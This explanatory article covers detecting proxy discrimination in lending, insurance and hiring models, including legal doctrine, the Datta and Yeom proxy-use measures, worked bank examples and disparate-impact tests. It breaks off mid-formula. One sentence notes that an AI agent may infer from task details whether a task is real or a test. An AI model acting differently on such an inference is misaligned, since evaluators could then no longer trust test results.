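# Detecting when a model's decisions rest on forbidden proxies it was never given directly

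## Why removing a forbidden trait from the data does not stop a model from using it

Lenders, insurers, employers and advertisers use statistical models that take in facts about a person and produce a prediction or a decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Anti-discrimination law forbids basing many of these decisions on certain traits. A *protected attribute* is a trait, such as race or sex, that a decision is not supposed to depend on. The simplest safeguard is to leave the trait out of the model's inputs, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness" or "fairness through blindness". This often fails because other inputs carry the same information. A *proxy* is a feature, or combination of features, that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. A *latent attribute* is a trait that is absent from the inputs but that a model could infer from them.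 Proxy detection is the attempt to find out whether a model's decisions rest on a proxy.

Proxies are older than machine learning. In the mid-twentieth century, after American legislatures barred banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many of these firms instead refused to serve mostly African American neighbourhoods. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, treat this practice, known as redlining, as the classic case of deliberate proxy discrimination. The firms knew that neighbourhood stood in for race, but a developer who trains a model on thousands of variables may introduce a proxy without knowing or intending it.

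American law still gives firms a reason to delete protected traits from their data. It distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which is a marked difference in outcomes between groups, whatever the cause. Disparate treatment requires intent or an explicit classification. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) reports that most scholars have therefore assumed that leaving the trait out is enough to avoid disparate treatment, unless someone chose the other variables to disadvantage a group.

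### How the missing trait comes back

Sometimes a single input is enough to reveal a forbidden trait. Weerts and colleagues point out that a postal code can be a proxy for ethnicity in a city where neighbourhoods divide along ethnic lines. In other cases, the trait is revealed only by a combination of data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) contrasts the first name on a résumé, which can reveal gender by itself, with a browsing history, which reveals it only when taken as a whole.

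Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, measured how much more closely a combination of inputs can track race than any single input does. They took census and crime data on 1,994 American communities, removed the variables that measured race directly, and trained a linear model on the remaining 90 to predict the rate of violent crime. Their protected attribute was the gap between the Black and white shares of a community's residents. They scored association as the square of the correlation, so 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The single input most closely associated with race scored 0.73, while a weighted combination of 58 inputs, taken from inside the model, scored 0.85. The model's predictions were also more closely associated with race (0.65) than the actual crime rate was (0.48). These figures describe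 communities, not individual people.

A model could in principle carry all this information and make no use of it. What pushes it towards use is training, which adjusts the model until its predictions fit past outcomes as closely as possible. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, write out the consequence for an insurer. Let X be the permitted facts about a customer, d the customer's group, and μ(X, d) the best prediction of the customer's claims when the insurer knows both. The best prediction from X alone is then

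μ(X) = Σ μ(X, d) · P(d | X), summed over the groups d.

The prediction without the trait is an average of the predictions with it, weighted by the probability that the customer belongs to each group given everything else about them. The formula therefore includes an inference about the customer's group, even if no line of code performs it.

Suppose that drivers in one group average 100 a year in claims, drivers in the other average 200, and location makes no further difference. In a district where 80% of drivers belong to the costlier group, the best price based on location alone is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180. In a district where 20% do, it is 120. Because of who their neighbours are, a driver in the first district pays 60 more than a driver from the same group in the second, even though their expected claims are the same.

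In the same formula, the weights matter unless μ(X, d) is equal for every group. In that case, the trait adds nothing once the other facts are known, and deleting it is harmless. When a predictive variable is left out of a model, the variables that correlate with it absorb part of its role. Economists call this omitted variable bias. Tschantz's *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) applies the idea to machine learning, where the training algorithm may combine several inputs into a stand-in that recovers the missing variable's usefulness.

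Lindholm and colleagues propose to break the link by giving every customer the same weights, for instance each group's share of all policyholders. With two groups of equal size, every driver in the example would pay 150. But to compute μ(X, d), the insurer needs to know the group of at least some of its customers, so a firm that has deleted the column everywhere can no longer make this correction.

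### The argument of Prince and Schwarcz

Law professors Prince and Schwarcz use this mechanism to predict when deletion will fail. A developer gives a learning program past data and a target, and the program keeps whatever correlations help predict the target, regardless of why they hold. Prince and Schwarcz call a trait "directly predictive" when no neutral data available to the model captures its predictive power more directly. A model without access to such a trait can still reduce its error by using anything that correlates with it. More data and better methods improve the substitutes, and removing the obvious ones, such as postcode, leaves the less obvious ones in place. Prince and Schwarcz consider this substitution "virtually inevitable". They write that these systems "seek out" proxies, with the phrase in quotation marks because the systems are trained only to predict the target.

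Their clearest case is Huntington's disease, which a single gene causes. If the law bars an insurer's model from using the genetic test, family history or visits to a support group's website will still help predict claims. A trait can also be directly predictive because the real cause is hard to measure. Sex predicts young drivers' car insurance claims partly because girls tend to drive more carefully than boys, and insurers have had little direct data on care. As they collect more of it from devices in the car, a stand-in for sex improves the model's predictions less. Where the real cause is easy to record, proxy discrimination is possible but far from certain. If an employer needs tall workers but its model lacks data on height, the model may infer sex from viewing habits. Once height is in the data, inferring sex no longer improves the predictions.

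Prince and Schwarcz also distinguish a proxy from a coincidence. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic testing for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. It would probably stop predicting claims if the model already included genetic risk, but would predict them as well as before if the model already included race. The insurer is therefore using membership as a proxy for genetic information. The harm to African Americans is real, but Prince and Schwarcz see it as a side effect of a different kind.

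This argument is a deduction from how predictive models work, and it holds only when its condition is met. A scorecard with five inputs, none of them related to the trait, cannot rebuild the trait, so "inevitable" suits an insurer with thousands of data points per customer better than it suits a small lender. The condition is also hard to check. Prince and Schwarcz note that women's longer lives reflect a mix of hormones, social roles that nobody measures well, and habits such as smoking that an insurer could record. Suspicions about a proxy can also be wrong. Critics have long said that credit scores in car insurance stand in for race and income, but according to Prince and Schwarcz, much of the available evidence suggests that the scores measure how careful a policyholder is.

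### Deletion in practice

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool found users who resembled those on an advertiser's list. To settle a lawsuit over housing discrimination, the company agreed in 2019 to build a version for housing, credit and job advertisements that ignored age, gender, zip code and several other profile fields. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) made lists of 10,000 voters with known demographics, uploaded each list to both tools and ran the same advertisement to the resulting audiences. From a list of women only, the original tool reached an audience that was 96.1% women, and the version without the gender field reached one that was 91.2% women. To imitate an employer, the researchers also uploaded a list of Facebook's own staff. The new tool's audience for a job advertisement was 88% men, compared with 54% for an audience built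 from random phone numbers.

The evidence on race is weaker. Facebook did not report delivery by race, so Sapiezynski and colleagues estimated how much each audience overlapped with voter lists from North Carolina. An audience that the new tool built from Black voters included 62.3% of a large list of Black voters and 12.3% of a similar list of white voters. Most people in these audiences appeared on neither list, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

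The test was also severe, because the tool looked for people who resembled those on the uploaded list, and gender is the best predictor of who is on a list of women. Training would push a lender's model much less toward reconstructing gender if gender were only weakly related to repayment in the lender's data. Still, the company had removed the fields as agreed, and the researchers did not accuse it of doing so badly. Under a later settlement, in June 2022, Meta (formerly Facebook) stopped using the tool for housing advertisements, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

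The natural next step is to delete the proxies as well. Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, reports in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that this is still common in lending. Institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables and typically drop the ones they flag, which makes their models less accurate. The length of someone's credit history, for example, helps predict both their age and whether they will repay. Reviewers who check variables one at a time can also approve every variable in a combination that reveals the trait. Average measures can miss even a single revealing variable. In Sharma's example, a yes/no field is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few people inside it. On average, the field is a weak predictor of membership, but everyone with a "yes" is in the group.

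There is also no agreed list of which variables to delete. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, says that online purchases, location data or membership of a digital group may track race more closely than zip code or income. It argues that calling a variable a racial proxy is always partly a political judgement, and notes that courts have declined to apply the label to certain hairstyles that correlate strongly with race.

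### Models that read text and act

Newer systems may have no column to delete. A *language model* is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple numerical operations, that developers train on text to continue and respond to text. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes between input and output. Its *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes before its answer. An *agent* uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by searching files, running code or sending messages.

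Free text contains many possible proxies for a forbidden trait. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested five language models on setting interest rates for borrowers. The models' rates differed widely between groups even when the prompt contained only a credit score and an indirect cue to race. A name, an address or a college can be such a cue, and so can the pixels of an X-ray. For an agent, the hidden attribute can also be a fact about its situation, such as whether its current task is real or a test. Even if its instructions omit this fact, the agent may be able to infer it from details of the task.

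### What an auditor can reach

The tests an auditor can run depend on their access. At a minimum, they may have only *recorded decisions*: past inputs and the model's decisions on them, or, for an agent, logs of its prompts and tool calls. The auditor can use these records to compare groups if someone knows which group each person belongs to. Lenders usually do not know this, so, as Sharma explains, they estimate race from surnames and addresses. The audit therefore relies on proxies too, and errors in the estimates carry over into its results.

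An auditor who can run edited inputs through a model can change one fact about an applicant and see whether the decision changes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least this level of access, because it yields direct evidence about the system and requires no knowledge of how the system works inside. However, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody can try every input, that the findings depend on which ones the auditor picks, and that a system can pass simple statistical tests while its underlying reasoning stays biased. Proxies add another difficulty, because the auditor cannot edit the forbidden trait when the model has no field for it.

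An auditor with access to a model's *internals* (its learned parameters and activations) can look for the step where the model forms a stand-in for the trait, and alter that step. Usually only the developer, or an outsider the developer has authorized, has this access.

Papers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count partial views of a model's activations as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same term for access to logs and tool records without any view of the model's parameters. Because the labels vary, it is safer to describe the access plainly.

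### A bank with two rules

We can run every test on one small example, adapted from a set of loan models in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017).

A bank serves two groups of equal size, Blue and Green. In the Blue group, 80% of people live in the North district and 20% in the South. In the Green group, 20% live in the North and 80% in the South. Within each group in each district, half of the people have expressed high interest in a loan and half low interest. The bank's model is given each person's district and interest, but not their group. Guessing "Blue" for everyone in the North and "Green" for everyone in the South would be right 80% of the time, while interest alone would not help in guessing a person's group.

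The bank considers two rules. The plain rule approves everyone in the North and refuses everyone in the South. The masked rule approves only Northerners with high interest and Southerners with low interest. For 100 applicants from each group, the rules give the following results.

| District and interest | Blue applicants | Green applicants | PLAIN RULE | MASKED RULE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, high | 40 | 10 | approve | approve |
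| North, low | 40 | 10 | approve | refuse |
| South, high | 10 | 40 | refuse | refuse |
| South, low | 10 | 40 | refuse | approve |

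## What it means for a model to use a proxy

Both of the bank's rules depend on the applicant's district, which is a fairly good guide to the applicant's group. That cannot be enough to make district a forbidden proxy, because almost every fact about a person correlates at least weakly with race or sex, and a lender that had to drop every such fact would have almost nothing left to base its decisions on.

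A strong correlation with a protected attribute is not enough to make a feature a proxy for it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* describes a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele. The test result correlates with race because the allele does. But the model relies on the result because of its connection with the disease, so it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race, however strong the correlation.

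The size of a correlation also depends on which people the auditor counts. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool with an input that is unrelated to a protected attribute worldwide, strongly related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. The seller markets the tool everywhere, but most of its users are in Atlanta. An auditor who can choose the population, the measure and the variables to hold fixed can find a proxy almost anywhere, a practice Tschantz calls "proxy fishing".

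### The hard proxy problem

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson uses the term "hard proxy problem" for the question of what relation, beyond correlation, makes a decision based on a neutral feature a decision based on the protected attribute. In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2024), Johnson argues that we must answer this question before we can address proxy discrimination by algorithms. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), the law professor Deborah Hellman takes up the term, separates the question from the practical problem of stopping a learning program from finding substitutes for the protected attribute, and sorts the existing answers into statistical, historical and intentional ones.

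Prince and Schwarcz define a proxy statistically, as a feature that predicts the target only because it correlates with the protected attribute. On Johnson's historical account, past discrimination against a group must explain why the feature picks out the people it does, and the feature need not correlate with the attribute today.

The answer based on intent comes from American constitutional law. Massachusetts once gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs, at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it.

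Hellman shows that these answers conflict. On Prince and Schwarcz's account, membership in an online support group for people with a genetic disease is a proxy for the gene in a life insurer's model. On the historical account it probably is not, because people with the disease would seek each other out even if nobody had ever discriminated against them.

Suppose a bank's model, trained without racial data, uses postcode and disproportionately rejects Black and Latino borrowers. The historical account treats postcode as a proxy for race, but Prince and Schwarcz's account does not, because postcode also reflects wealth and income and would still predict repayment in a model that included race. On the intentional account, neither this case nor the previous one involves a proxy, and hardly any machine-learning model would use one unless someone had directed it to exclude a group.

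Hellman concludes that each answer captures a way people use the word, and that usage gives no reason to prefer one over another. It is more useful to ask when a decision based on the feature should be treated, legally and morally, as if it were based on the protected attribute. The answer depends on two older disputes. One is whether discriminating "because of" race requires race to be the decision-maker's own reason or only a cause of the decision. The other is why the law protects race and sex at all.

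Hellman herself thinks that a cause is enough, and that these attributes deserve protection because treating people differently by race or sex tends to demean them. A model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, therefore uses a proxy for sex, since excluding them expresses much the same thing as excluding women. Postcode in lending is a less clear case. A college that favours applicants whose parents have no degree does not use a proxy for race, even if it hopes to admit more Black and Latino students that way.

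Hellman objects that Johnson tests the historical theory against cases that feel "morally dubious", so the theory may be tracking moral judgements after all. Hellman's alternative accepts this openly, but it depends on what a postcode expresses, which no auditor can measure.

Johnson also distinguishes two ways an algorithm can reason with proxies. The features it uses may themselves be meaningfully about the group, or the algorithm may represent group membership explicitly. Johnson considers the second case ordinary discrimination. Evidence about a model's internals is directly relevant to whether that case applies.

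### Seven relationships under one name

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* breaks the technical and legal definitions into seven relationships between a feature, a protected attribute and a model's decisions. Applied to the bank, these relationships are as follows.

| Relationship | What it means | Plain rule | Masked rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The feature carries information about the attribute | Yes | Yes |
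| Use | The feature changes decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Target unused | The model does not use the attribute itself | Yes | Yes |
| Impact | Decisions correlate with the attribute | Yes | No |
| Consequential use | Using the feature produces that correlation | Yes | No |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the feature because of the information it carries about the attribute | Unknown | Unknown |
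| Substitution | The model uses the feature because it lacks the attribute | Unknown | Unknown |

The masked rule has no impact because it approves 50 of 100 applicants in each group. Whether it counts as proxy discrimination depends on which relationships a definition requires. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's policy is to bring disparate impact cases only when overall results differ between groups, so if these were hiring rules, the policy would cover only the plain rule. The definition by Datta and colleagues requires only capacity and use, so it covers both rules. Tschantz also discusses a causal definition by Kilbertus and colleagues, under which a proxy must be downstream of the attribute in a causal diagram.

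The last two rows are unknown because we can't tell from the rules why the bank chose them. For a trained model, an auditor might retrain with the attribute included and check whether the feature's weight falls. Tschantz shows how this test can mislead. Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear model, spreads weight across inputs that carry the same information. It may give two such inputs a weight of 0.5 each, but give either one a weight of 1 if the other is removed, so by this test each is a proxy for the other.

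Tschantz finds no subset of the seven that is clearly necessary and sufficient, and concludes that "proxy discrimination" refers to a cluster of concerns. Any attempt to define it exactly and eliminate it must either adopt an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification. The definitions below are all narrow, so this warning applies to them, but they can still be useful to an auditor who knows what they leave out.

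### Capacity and use in European law

In EU and British law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected attribute. It requires no intent, and a defendant can almost never justify it. Weerts and colleagues propose that a claimant can show direct discrimination by an algorithm by establishing separately that a criterion has the *capacity* to stand in for the attribute and that the model *uses* it to the claimant's disadvantage. For example, a model could predict skin colour from the pixels in face photographs, but a model trained on those photographs does not necessarily use that information.

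For capacity, courts require an "inextricable link" between the criterion and the protected attribute. They have found one between pregnancy and sex, and between marriage and sexual orientation in countries where same-sex couples cannot marry. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men, and it did not matter that it affected only those aged 60 to 64. British courts have taken the case to mean that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute.

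The EU's Court of Justice applies a somewhat looser test. It has held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief can discriminate directly on grounds of religion, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. Weerts and colleagues see a deterministic link in most of the cases, meaning that without the attribute, the person would have been on the other side of the criterion. The bank's plain rule would probably not count as direct discrimination under the British test, because it refuses 20 Blue applicants along with 80 Green ones. A claim would then have to be for indirect discrimination, which a bank can try to justify.

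A combination of features can also create a link. If a school once admitted only boys but now admits girls too, attendance alone may not reveal a person's sex, but attendance and a high enough age together do. Courts have not yet shown how complicated a combination they will accept.

A criterion counts as used only if it significantly influenced the outcome, though it need not be the main cause. A British tribunal rejected a sex discrimination claim from a woman whose manager dismissed her after their relationship ended. She argued that she would have kept her job had she been a man. The tribunal treated her sex as part of the background and the breakdown of the relationship as the reason for her dismissal. Weerts and colleagues offer their framework as a way to build the clearest cases of direct discrimination, so a model that passes its test could still discriminate directly in some other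 way.

### Splitting a model in two

Datta and colleagues define capacity and use as quantities an auditor can calculate. They treat the model as a program and split it into an intermediate computation and the rest of the program, which takes the intermediate result as input. *Proxy use* occurs when the intermediate result is associated with a protected attribute and also changes the decision. In the masked rule, the intermediate computation is "does the applicant live in the North?" The rest of the program combines the answer with the applicant's interest.

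To measure association, let X be the intermediate result and Z the protected attribute. The entropy H is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Z is known, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The association is

d = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z).

The measure d is 0 when the two variables are independent and 1 when each fully determines the other. At the bank, people are split evenly between two groups, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Within each group, district is an 80/20 split, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty. Within each district, group is also an 80/20 split, which leaves another 0.722 bits, for a total of 1.444. The uncertainty about the pair is 1 + 0.722 = 1.722 bits, so d = 1 − 1.444/1.722, or about 0.16.

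To measure influence, the auditor keeps everything else about an applicant fixed, replaces the intermediate result with that of a randomly chosen person, and records how often the decision changes. Half of all people live in each district, so the replacement differs from the original half the time. Under either rule, switching the district always reverses the decision. The influence is therefore 0.5, the highest value possible for a yes/no step.

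The plain rule and the masked rule thus contain the same step with the same two scores, but the association between final decisions and group is 0.16 under the plain rule and 0 under the masked rule.

### Why association runs in both directions

Datta and colleagues require the intermediate result and the attribute to predict each other. Suppose a bank lends only in certain postcodes, and its list mixes mostly white areas with mostly Black ones so that being on the list is unrelated to race. An applicant's full postcode still predicts race, so a test that required prediction only in that direction would count this harmless rule as proxy use. The two-way measure singles out the part of the postcode that lines up with race, which this rule does not use. The requirement matters for machine learning because a model's inputs, taken together, will often reveal almost any attribute.

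Requiring a proxy and the protected attribute to reveal each other can have odd results. In a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, a locker number reveals its user's sex, but sex does not reveal the locker number. By this definition, the changing room is a proxy for sex but the locker number is not. Datta and colleagues reply, according to Tschantz, that a program can produce a proxy from the locker number by using it to work out the changing room.

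In the bank example, suppose each district consists of 100 equally sized postcodes, each with the same mix of groups as the district. You can still guess someone's group correctly 80% of the time from their postcode, just as you can from their district. But knowing their group tells you very little about which postcode they live in, so d falls from 0.16 to 0.03.

### Where to set the thresholds

In practice, an auditor flags a step when its association and its influence both exceed chosen thresholds. The association scale is easy to misread, so the comparison below relates it to how accurately someone's group can be guessed from the step, assuming a yes/no step, two groups of equal size, and evenly spread errors.

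| Correct guesses | d |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.85 |

A threshold of 0.2 would clear both of the bank's rules, although district gives away a person's group four times out of five.

Scores fall further when a feature is revealing for only some people. Weerts and colleagues examined Adult, a set of American census records on 48,842 people, and found that the field for a person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.271 for association with sex, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet 19,715 of the recorded husbands were men and one was a woman, and 2,328 of the wives were women and three were men. The other categories, such as "unmarried", lower the score because they contain many people of both sexes. For a step that checks only whether someone is a wife, these counts give a d of about 0.07, even though 99.9% of the wives are women. A British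 court would look only at the people the criterion disadvantaged, and would see an almost exact match with sex.

Datta and colleagues met the same problem in data from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about promotion exams taken by 118 firefighters in New Haven. They examined the rule that only top scorers were eligible. The rule's overall output had an association of 0.044 with minority status, compared with 0.051 for its lieutenant branch and 0.060 for its captain branch. Everyone who qualified for lieutenant was white, even though these associations look negligible. Datta and colleagues point out that the branches have stronger associations than the final output, which suggests comparing steps within one model before applying a fixed cut-off.

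The strength of a proxy may also matter morally. *Learning to Discriminate*, a paper on criminal sentencing, argues that using a risk tool that has learned a perfect proxy for race would probably be worse than using a traditional one that tracks race imperfectly, at least on some explanations of why discrimination is wrong.

### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

A definition that depends on how a program is written may seem inelegant. It would be simpler to define proxy use by a model's behaviour alone, that is, by which output it gives for each input. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can meet four reasonable conditions at once:

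- **Explicit use.** If a model takes the protected attribute as an input and the attribute can change its output, the model has proxy use.
- **Preprocessing.** Replacing an input with a calculation that always gives the same value does not remove proxy use.
- **Dummy.** Adding an input that the model ignores does not change the verdict.
- **Independence.** If the inputs carry no information about the attribute, the model does not have proxy use.

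A small example shows the conflict. Let A and B be independent yes/no facts about a person, each true of half the population. A person belongs to the protected group exactly when A and B differ. A model receives A, B and group membership, and approves a person when exactly one of B and group membership is true. Membership can change the decision, so the model counts as using a proxy under the explicit-use definition.

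If we delete the membership column and let the program work out membership from A and B, the preprocessing condition implies that it still has proxy use. But the two uses of B cancel out, so the program approves exactly those people for whom A is true, just like a model that reads A and ignores B. Since A alone carries no information about membership, the dummy and independence conditions together imply that there is no proxy use. The three conditions therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), a companion paper, gives the general proof and applies the same definition to privacy, for example to a shop that infers pregnancy from purchases.

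Their solution is to judge the program as written. The long program has proxy use because it contains a step that computes membership, and changing that step's result would change the decision, whereas the program "approve if A" does not have proxy use. One objection is that the two programs reach the same decision on each applicant, so the long one does no harm that the short one avoids. This is a real drawback of the definition, which can flag a step whose effect disappears before the decision.

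The masked rule's effects cancel in the group totals but not for individuals, since a Northerner with low interest would get the loan if they lived in the South. An auditor who could edit applications would notice this without seeing the program, because district is a single input. Access to the internals matters more when a model builds its proxy from many inputs, none suspicious on its own.

### Searching for proxies, and what the search can miss

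The detection algorithm calculates the association and influence of every sub-expression in a program and returns those above both thresholds. It finds every case that fits the definition. Datta and colleagues tried it on a decision tree, a branching series of yes/no tests, which they had trained on the Adult data with gender removed to predict who earned more than $50,000. The algorithm flagged the tree's first test, which concerned relationship status, and the tree's final output.

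A repair algorithm then replaced part of the program with a constant, selecting the replacement that reduced accuracy the least. It kept the relationship test but replaced a later test on education, which greatly reduced the relationship test's influence.

The search examines one expression at a time, although it can regroup the terms of a sum. Many weak proxies in different parts of a program can therefore add up to a strong one that the search misses. Suppose someone rewrites the masked rule, without changing how it treats any applicant, as a chain of 200 tests, one for each postcode, with a separate check of the applicant's interest after each. No single expression then stands for "lives in the North". Replacing one postcode test's result with that of a random person would change at most about 1% of decisions, and the postcode field as a whole has an association of only 0.03.

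A dishonest firm could deliberately scatter a proxy in this way. Datta and colleagues assume the firm is honest, but training could also scatter a proxy without any dishonesty. Their method works on decision trees, linear models and similar programs, but they note that a deep neural network written out as such a program would be far too large. For neural networks, researchers instead use small classifiers called probes to look for attributes in the activations.

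### Proxies in linear models

Yeom and colleagues close part of this gap for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. They let a step include any fraction of each input's contribution:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1.

Here the X's are the inputs, the β's are the weights the model learned, and the α's are the fractions the auditor includes. Many weak inputs can now count together as one proxy. Association is measured by squared correlation, and influence by the variance of P divided by the variance of the model's predictions.

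Because there are infinitely many such combinations, the auditor uses an optimization program to find the most influential one whose association exceeds the threshold. The exact problem can be hard to solve, so Yeom and colleagues also give a faster approximation. It never misses a proxy but can raise false alarms, because it overestimates influence. Their searches took less than a second.

They advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, which for association means a correlation of about 0.22. The 0.05 limit does not carry over to the entropy measure, d, because the two measures can give different values for the same feature. The bank's district has a squared correlation of 0.36 but a d of 0.16.

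Yeom and colleagues studied the Strategic Subject List, a model with eight inputs that the Chicago police used to score people's risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. Its creator said the model avoided variables that could lead to discrimination. Yeom and colleagues did not have the model itself, so they used records on 290,085 people to train an imitation that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. Among combinations of inputs whose association with race was at least 0.02, the highest influence on the imitation's scores was 0.23. Among those with an association of at least 0.05, the highest was below 0.01. The imitation therefore contained no proxy for race by their suggested thresholds, and its possible proxies for gender were even weaker.

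The crime model described earlier gave the opposite result, with an influence of 0.34 for its 58-input stand-in for race. Another combination had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning it varied 14.5 times as much as the predictions. This was possible because other inputs cancelled most of its effect, much as the two uses of B cancelled in the small case above. A high influence score therefore does not show that a proxy accounts for much of the final prediction.

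### Who decides which uses are acceptable

These calculations can't determine whether a use is wrong. Datta and colleagues leave that to a "normative judgment oracle", meaning people who rule on each flagged step. In a small set of Japanese credit records, for example, they removed gender and trained a decision tree that first tested whether the applicant had a job. That test had a stronger association with gender (0.020) than the tree's final output (0.005), but they note that a lender could defend it as a business necessity.

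Yeom and colleagues build one such judgement into their search by letting the auditor exempt an input. The exemption covers a proxy only if the proxy disappears without that input and is not much more closely associated with the protected attribute than the input itself. When they exempted gang membership in the Chicago model, the input most strongly associated with race, every remaining combination had an association below 0.033. Most of the proxy use therefore came from gang membership, and excusing it depends on accepting gang membership as a legitimate ground for the score. In the crime model, exempting any single input made little difference, because closely related inputs took its place.

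The measurements also depend on having a column that records the protected attribute separately from the features under test. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that nobody can cleanly separate race from its proxies, because officials have long used those proxies to assign people to races. When Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, sought American citizenship in 1920, the law restricted naturalization to "free white persons" and people of African descent. The appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether Thind was white, and its question described him by caste, ancestry and birthplace.

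Hellman thinks the distinction between a proxy for a trait and a part of that trait matters less in practice than it seems to. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, the employer has to meet the same burden of justification whether wheelchair use is called a proxy for disability or a part of it.

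## Comparing outcomes between groups

Searching a program step by step for proxies requires access to the program. Most outsiders have, at best, a list of applicants and the decision on each one. If the list also gives each person's group, outsiders can test for disparate impact by comparing how often the model selects people from each group. This test comes from American employment law.

### From *Griggs* to the four-fifths rule

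The doctrine of disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a US Supreme Court case about a power station in North Carolina. Until July 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers there only in its labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. On the day the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company began to require new workers outside the labour department to pass two aptitude tests and have a high school diploma. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so they would exclude about half of them. White employees who had joined before the company required diplomas continued to do the same jobs satisfactorily.

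A lower court found no discriminatory purpose and ruled for the company. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Act also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The requirements disqualified Black workers at a substantially higher rate, and the company had not shown that the requirements were related to job performance. The Court did not need to decide whether a diploma was a proxy for race.

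*Griggs* set no threshold for how large a difference has to be. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), supplied one in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are selected. An auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Under the EEOC (2024) regulations, agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact", the guidelines' term for disparate impact.

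The bank's plain rule approves 80 of 100 Blue applicants and 20 of 100 Green ones. The ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, far below the limit. The masked rule approves 50 of 100 in each group, so its ratio is 1.

The ratio depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92 and the lender passes. But the lender refuses 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so members of the second group are five times as likely to be refused.

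### Allowing for chance

The guidelines do not treat four-fifths as a fixed boundary. A smaller difference can count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A significance test calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if both groups really had the same selection rate. A common version uses

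z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. Chance produces a z above about 2 or below about −2 only 5% of the time, which is the usual cut-off. For the plain rule, z is 8.5.

Suppose instead that only ten people from each group apply, and the bank approves five Blue applicants and three Green ones. The ratio is 0.6, but handing out the eight approvals at random would produce a gap of two or more about 65% of the time. With 10,000 applicants from each group and approval rates of 50% and 48%, the ratio is 0.96, which is close to parity, yet z is 2.8. A large lender will find statistically significant gaps in almost every comparison, so it also needs to measure their size.

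### Comparing similar applicants

Neither calculation shows why the rates differ, so a disparity gives the auditor a reason to look for a proxy but doesn't show that there is one. Suppose a second bank approves everyone whose debts are below a fixed share of their income, and 60% of Blue applicants and 40% of Green ones qualify. The ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. But debt would still predict repayment in a model that knew everyone's group, so it is not a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition. A search for proxy use with a low enough threshold would still flag the debt rule, and people would have to judge whether it was acceptable.

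Auditors therefore often compare people who are alike in legitimate respects. They can do this by sorting applicants into bands, for example by debt, and comparing approval rates within each band. With many factors, they fit a regression instead:

log-odds of approval = a + b · group + c₁ · factor₁ + c₂ · factor₂ + …

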